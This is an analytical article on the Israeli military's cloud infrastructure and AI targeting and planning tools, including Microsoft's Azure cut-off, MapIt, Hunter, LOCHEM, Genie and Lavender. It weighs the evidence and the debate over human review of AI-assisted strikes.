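Smith gave a general rule as his reason, quoted in Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*: "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians." He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting. According to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*, this evidence included information on the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. A cloud company can therefore learn from usage records that a customer may be breaking its terms, without opening the customer's files.

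Israeli officials and commentators disagreed about the damage. According to Lawfare, military officials told Israeli news outlets that Unit 8200 had expected the decision and had backed up the data beforehand. An opinion article from the Israel Democracy Institute, *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, argued that the decision had already affected signals intelligence. The timing supports the officials' account of the recordings, since the unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Losing the AI tools may have done more harm, and officials had good reason to play that down.

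Intelligence sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the archive to AWS, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not answer when the Guardian asked whether it knew of the plan. It is unconfirmed whether the calls reached AWS. The November 2026 reports of intelligence on Amazon's servers make this more plausible, but the photographs those reports focus on went there early in the war, long before Microsoft's decision.

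Besides capacity, Amazon could have offered the army protection against being cut off. The ministry had bought the disputed Microsoft services under a standard commercial contract, which the company could end on its own. The leaked Nimbus terms reportedly bar Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of use, and impose heavy penalties for withdrawal. These terms would protect the archive only if the army bought the storage through Nimbus, and +972 could not establish whether the earlier Amazon system came under that contract.

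### Dependence after the cut-off

The decision strengthened the argument about dependence. In late 2025 The Jerusalem Post wrote that the IDF was still far from basing its operations on Nimbus and relied "largely on Microsoft servers". The newspaper was presumably describing only the army's commercial computing, because otherwise the claim would contradict everything officers have said about Mamram's cloud. Even then, it is hard to reconcile with Kushnir's account of a migration from Azure to Google and Amazon, which he said the war had accelerated. The newspaper gave no figures, and Kushnir's company works on such migrations.

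By 2026 the Defence Ministry was also buying from Israeli suppliers. It placed a 14.9 million shekel order with Jeen Defense for a "sovereign AI platform" to support intelligence, operations and decision-making, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Defense wins 14.9m NIS defense AI contract*. The order was far smaller than the Nimbus contract. In November 2026 Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, was still warning about reliance on foreign AI companies and calling for independent data centres.

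Owning a data centre reduces the military's dependence on outside companies but does not end it. Military Intelligence's computer systems suffered repeated outages during the war, some lasting hours, according to internal documents from Cisco, its American network supplier, that the Guardian obtained and ynet described. Senior defence officials threatened to cancel the relationship, which had brought Cisco about $67 million in three years. Cisco solved the faults after months of work, during which it sent employees to military sites in Israel, including Sapir's.

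## The AI applications said to run on the cloud

In her July 2024 lecture, Dembinsky called the internal cloud a "weapons platform", a term normally used for something that carries a weapon, such as a tank or an aircraft. According to Responsible Statecraft, the cloud included applications for marking bombing targets, a portal for live drone footage from Gaza, and systems for fire, command and control. In a January 2026 article that Rosenne quotes, Grossman similarly called the army's digital tools a critical means of warfare.

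Neither officer was speaking specifically about AI. A program that plays video or draws a map can help soldiers attack without using machine learning, so each application needs its own evidence that it uses AI.

### Z-Tube, MapIt and Hunter

Z-Tube is a video site that looks much like YouTube. The Z stands for Zahal, the Hebrew acronym for the IDF. According to Rosenne, a unit called Maof, which develops communications platforms, launched it in 2017 and expanded it greatly for the ground invasion. Users can watch and rewind live video from drones, aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles. They can also draw a shape on a map to see which cameras filmed that area and when, so an officer looking into an explosion can go straight to the right minute. An army article that Rosenne cites compares the site's storage to that of about 100,000 phones. At 128 gigabytes a phone, that would be nearly 13 petabytes,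 about as much as the army kept on Microsoft's servers in July 2024.

No account describes Z-Tube as using AI, and a search by place and time needs only a record of where each camera pointed. Rosenne does mention AI in other systems, such as one that warns of hostile drones. The first version of that system only showed commanders past incidents, and the developers added an AI model later. Rosenne's silence about AI in Z-Tube is therefore mild evidence that it had none.

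MapIt is a shared interactive map on which soldiers mark targets in real time. A security source told +972 and Local Call that targets were its heaviest layer: "It looks like every house has a target." The evidence for AI is better here. In a 2026 interview with Col. Rotem Beshi, the commander of Matzpen, The Jerusalem Post reported that MapIt integrates AI. Beshi said the program takes in a text or a video, categorises where the data came from and displays it on the map. Simple rules could sort reports by source, but finding the location in a message such as "two men by the school north of the junction" would probably need a language model. Beshi did not say how often the program misplaces an event. His description dates from 2026, so it does not show that MapIt used AI in October 2023.

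Accounts of Hunter differ. According to Responsible Statecraft, it signals targets in Gaza and uses AI to detect patterns of behaviour. Birenbaum, who by then commanded Matzpen, presented it at the conference where Dembinsky spoke. Rosenne, who does not mention AI, writes that the army developed Hunter quickly at the start of the war to manage and carry out fire on targets that forces discover in the field. Detecting behaviour helps decide who or what is a target, whereas software that manages fire passes on a target somebody has already found. Hunter may do both, or it may have changed over time. The claim about AI is credible because Matzpen's commander presented the application, but nobody has said publicly which behaviour it looks for or how often it is wrong.

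Hunter is also separate from Tashan, a system that displays rocket launches and impacts. The air force uses Tashan to find launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after they fire, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Deploys AI Agents Across Multiple Fronts*.

The best evidence of what runs on Mamram's machines comes from Lt. S., who leads the cloud's network team. He said in an October 2025 army article, which Rosenne reproduces, that everything from routine administrative apps to secret attack systems was based on his unit's servers. He named MapIt, Z-Tube and the target bank (the army's database of targets), but not Hunter.

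### From a drone's camera to a strike

Lt. S. compared his team to a sophisticated pipe that carries information from the soldier in the field, through the server, to the cell that directs a strike, and back again. Beshi told The Jerusalem Post that intelligence first finds a target, and operational staff then plan the strike, obtain approval, attack and assess the damage. In March 2026, Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, another interview with Beshi, reported that computer vision models had become part of the army's battle management tools.

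These accounts make it possible to follow one item of data most of the way. Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher beside a warehouse:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The video reaches Z-Tube on Mamram's servers. | Documented by Lt. S. |
| A person or a program recognises the launcher. | Inferred. Ynet mentions vision models, but nobody describes one working on Z-Tube video. |
| The launcher appears on MapIt. | Documented. Soldiers can mark it, and Beshi says the software can also place reports on the map. |
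| A commander sees the mark. | Documented by Lt. S. and Beshi. |
| The mark becomes an entry in the target bank. | Inferred. No account explains who transfers it or what they check. |
| Planners match the target with an aircraft and a bomb. | Documented for the Iran campaigns. |
| A person approves the strike. | Stated by the army, which has published no records of approvals. |

An AI error would matter most in the two inferred steps. A vision model might mistake a water tank for a launcher, and a mark based only on suspicion might enter the target bank as fact.

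Some of the recognition may happen before the video reaches Mamram. In June 2026 Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site, reported on internal documents about AI in the army's drone operations. They describe a "flying server" named SITS and autonomous systems that analyse intelligence and build up a target bank. The term "flying server" suggests that SITS processes data aboard the aircraft, in which case the cloud would receive completed detections. The army replied that the technology was an aid and did not replace human judgement.

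### The strikes on Yemen and Iran

Rosenne gives Lt. S.'s account of a series of air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen in May 2025, under a heading about one "cloud" that affects strikes in Gaza, Yemen and Iran. The air force, the navy, Military Intelligence and the C4I directorate all needed the target bank, MapIt and Z-Tube at the same time. A few hours before take-off, the team discovered a communications fault in some of the aircraft's systems that could have made the video from the air less accurate. They began checking every route the data took and located the fault after hours of work. They fixed it 45 minutes before the operation was due to start, and the aircraft then took off.

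His story shows that an air strike some 2,000 kilometres away depended on Mamram's cloud. But he described only storing and moving data, which is not evidence of AI. The storage fault during the June 2025 campaign against Iran is not evidence of AI either.

The claims about Iran that come closest to AI concern LOCHEM (Ynet spells it "Loham"), a system that Matzpen developed. It links the target bank to the available aircraft, munitions, fuel and ground forces so that planners can lay out a wave of strikes. Each choice affects the others, so if a planner moves one target forward by 20 minutes, the aircraft may need a tanker that another formation was going to use. With hundreds of aircraft, people working by telephone would take a long time to find all such conflicts. Another Matzpen system, GantIT, keeps the timetable for the whole army and helps prevent two units from attacking the same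 target.

LOCHEM first went into operation in June 2025, after years of development, and Matzpen officers told an army publication that it was used for most of the strike planning in that campaign. Beshi made a stronger claim about the war that began in February 2026, telling The Jerusalem Post that LOCHEM handled all the planning for attacks on Iran. The two claims are consistent if the air force came to rely on the system between the wars, as Beshi told Ynet. All of these statements come from the unit that built LOCHEM.

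It is less certain that LOCHEM uses AI. Ordinary scheduling software can match aircraft to targets without learning from data. Beshi told Ynet that the army had tools for building attack plans and assessing damage, and that "this would not be possible without AI", but he did not say which tools he meant. LOCHEM closely resembles an earlier system, Fire Factory, which The Japan Times (2023) described as an AI model. Fire Factory calculated munition loads, assigned thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and proposed a schedule. No source says that LOCHEM was developed from it.

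Beshi's best-known claim is that gathering certain data for operational decisions used to take days and now takes hours, or in some cases minutes. He did not say that the army now goes from finding a target to bombing it in minutes, and he gave no example with before-and-after times. When the newspaper asked how the system had affected the order of 2,600 military-industrial targets and 2,200 targets connected with the Iranian regime's strength, he declined to give specifics.

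A US official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Israel was responsible for the strikes on Iran's leaders. The cybersecurity company Cyberoo, citing The Washington Post, says that units such as 8200 use classified platforms to follow a target's digital traces, but nobody has reported that those platforms run on Mamram's cloud.

### The AI division and the two "factories"

The army closed Lotem in December 2025 and moved Mamram into a new AI division, Bina, under an officer identified only as Brig. Gen. B. Bina also took in Matzpen, the software unit Shahar, the army's AI centre of excellence and its computing school, according to Ynet's *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'*. Dembinsky took over the communications and electronic warfare division, and Grossman took charge of building up the forces of the C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate. Mamram still belongs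 to that directorate but is now in a division whose main purpose is AI.

Globes' *IDF restructures tech divisions* says the army made the change because training AI models in one place makes the data easier to protect, and because training is so expensive that the army did not want several units paying for it separately. Most of the AI uses that Globes lists, such as summarising radio conversations and producing a first investigation of an incident within minutes, do not involve choosing targets.

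One of the division's products is Genie, an internal chatbot. According to Ynet's *Like ChatGPT, only secret*, the developers added retrieval-augmented generation to an open-source language model. When a commander asks which unit first raided a certain hospital, the software searches the army's databases for relevant records and passes them to the model with the question, so that it can write an answer from them. This is much cheaper than training a new model, and the answers can draw on today's reports. But the search may return the wrong record, or the model may misread the right one. A captain who worked on Genie called accuracy the biggest challenge. By March 2026 the army had built Genie into its core command systems, and Ynet reported that it advised commanders on how to manage combat.

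During the 2026 war, Haaretz reported that AI infrastructure from the Gaza war was now fully operational in the fighting in Iran and Lebanon. Asharq Al-Awsat relayed the report and described it as the military's first confirmation. Beshi used the infrastructure's name, the "Operational Data and AI Factory", in his interview with Ynet, so Haaretz is not the only source for the name. Cyberoo's summary of the Haaretz report describes a centralised model on a military cloud, with MapIt, a tool for building dashboards without programming, and AI agents that split a complex task into parts and collect data for each. Such an agent might answer "What threatens this convoy?" by querying the launch records, the drone video and the map in turn.

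The "military cloud" is most likely Mamram's, since Mamram hosts MapIt and is in the same division as Matzpen, which coordinates the development. But Cyberoo's account is second-hand, and it ends by recommending that companies centralise their data, which is close to Cyberoo's own business. A senior officer was more cautious in Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, saying that some agents were already in use but not disclosing in which systems.

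Mamram is planning its own "AI factory", which would be hardware, unlike Matzpen's databases and AI tools. The army says Matzpen's factory is working. Mamram's commander, Col. Gilad Yavin, said in December 2025 that the planned factory would have tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, and would use infrastructure from "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out such chips. Rosenne takes this from a trade-press article with a headline saying the factory would arrive within a year.

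### How large the AI effort is

Rough estimates suggest that Yavin was planning for several times the AI computing the army had when he announced his plan. Globes reported that the army had tripled its number of GPUs since 6 October 2023 and doubled the electricity it used for AI "to nearly 4 additional megawatts", which could mean either the total or the increase. A modern data-centre GPU, with its share of the server and the cooling, needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so 4 megawatts would run about 2,700 GPUs, while 20,000 would need about 30 megawatts.

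Another purchase suggests a similar scale. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise won a tender worth tens of millions of shekels to build the army an AI supercomputer. If a top-end GPU costs about 100,000 shekels, 50 million shekels would buy at most 500, with nothing left for the rest of the system. Neither figure is specific to Mamram, and the army has not said what share of its GPUs serves the operational cloud. Rosenne describes the cloud as "dozens of servers", which seems too few for a system that serves the whole army. The description may refer only to the part that one team looked after.

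Ynet reported strikes on more than 15,000 targets in 15 days in March 2026, an average of about 42 an hour. That figure does not measure what AI contributed. The air force also had more aircraft over Iran than earlier campaigns might have allowed, American forces were fighting alongside it, and Beshi said the army had prepared many of the strike plans in advance.

The public figures on accuracy concern warnings to Israelis. Beshi told The Jerusalem Post that the first alerts for an Iranian missile covered an area with two million people, and that joint AI research had reduced this to 900,000 and sometimes fewer. He did not say whether any missile landed outside the smaller area. He also said that an application warned troops in Lebanon about an anti-tank missile within two seconds, and that they took cover unharmed. One success is little evidence of how often such warnings are false or come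 too late.

By 2026, the claim that the army uses AI widely is well supported. No officer has given an error rate for MapIt, Hunter, LOCHEM or Genie, and outsiders cannot judge from these figures how well the AI works in an attack.

### Lavender and human review

The error rate that critics quote most often is for Lavender, a different kind of system. This Military Intelligence program processed information on most of Gaza's residents and listed suspected militants, including junior ones, for assassination. According to Responsible Statecraft, the army attacked many of them in their homes early in the war and killed entire families. The army later concluded that Lavender was not reliable enough and used it less. +972 and Local Call could not confirm whether civilian companies had helped to develop it.

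No source reports that Lavender runs on Mamram's cloud. Its recommendations could have reached Mamram's servers if officers entered them in the target bank, but nobody has documented this. The same caution applies to Habsora, which selects targets for air strikes. An intelligence source blamed Habsora for turning the army into a "mass assassination factory".

In March 2026 Common Dreams quoted the journalist Jacob Ward as saying that Israel had approved AI-selected killings in Gaza in 20 seconds and accepted a 10% error rate. The figures match +972's earlier reporting on Lavender. Ward added that the same systems were now in use over Iran. The officers named LOCHEM and MapIt, so their accounts do not support this claim, but they do not rule it out either.

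Officers reply that people make the decisions. Karadi, the chief signal officer at the start of the war, said that no machine did anything automatically, and Aviad Dagan said in December 2025 that AI agents would not replace soldiers and commanders. An IDF official told reporters in 2023 that human operators vetted each target and each raid plan. RUSI, a British defence think tank, writes that military lawyers must sign off on every target proposed by a person or by AI, even when there are hundreds in a day.

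These statements could all be accurate without answering the critics' main objection, which is that a person who has 20 seconds, sees only the machine's conclusion and expects it to be right can approve a strike without really reviewing it. A useful review needs time, access to the underlying evidence and a real possibility of rejecting the strike. The pace in Iran does not prove that such reviews were missing there, because officers could have examined a fixed missile factory months before the war. They would have had much less time to review a strike on a man moving around Gaza. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that procedures within Gaza are believed to differ between sectors and commanders.

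Better software would not necessarily reduce civilian deaths, either. RUSI argues that most of the civilian harm from Israeli air strikes is intentional and accounted for, meaning that officers know roughly what a strike will do before they approve it. If so, the death toll depends more on how many civilians commanders are willing to kill than on how often a program picks the wrong building. AI can still increase the harm by supplying more targets, even if commanders apply the same limit to each strike. At an average of two civilian deaths per strike, 50 strikes a day would kill 100 civilians and 250 would kill 500, even if every target were correct.

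Ben Daniel (2026) goes further in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. On this view, a signature on every target is no reassurance, because the signatures make the whole campaign look lawful. Evidence about any one application can't easily answer this objection, because it concerns the campaign as a whole. But the objection does not depend on AI alone, since a large enough staff of human analysts could have produced the same appearance more slowly.
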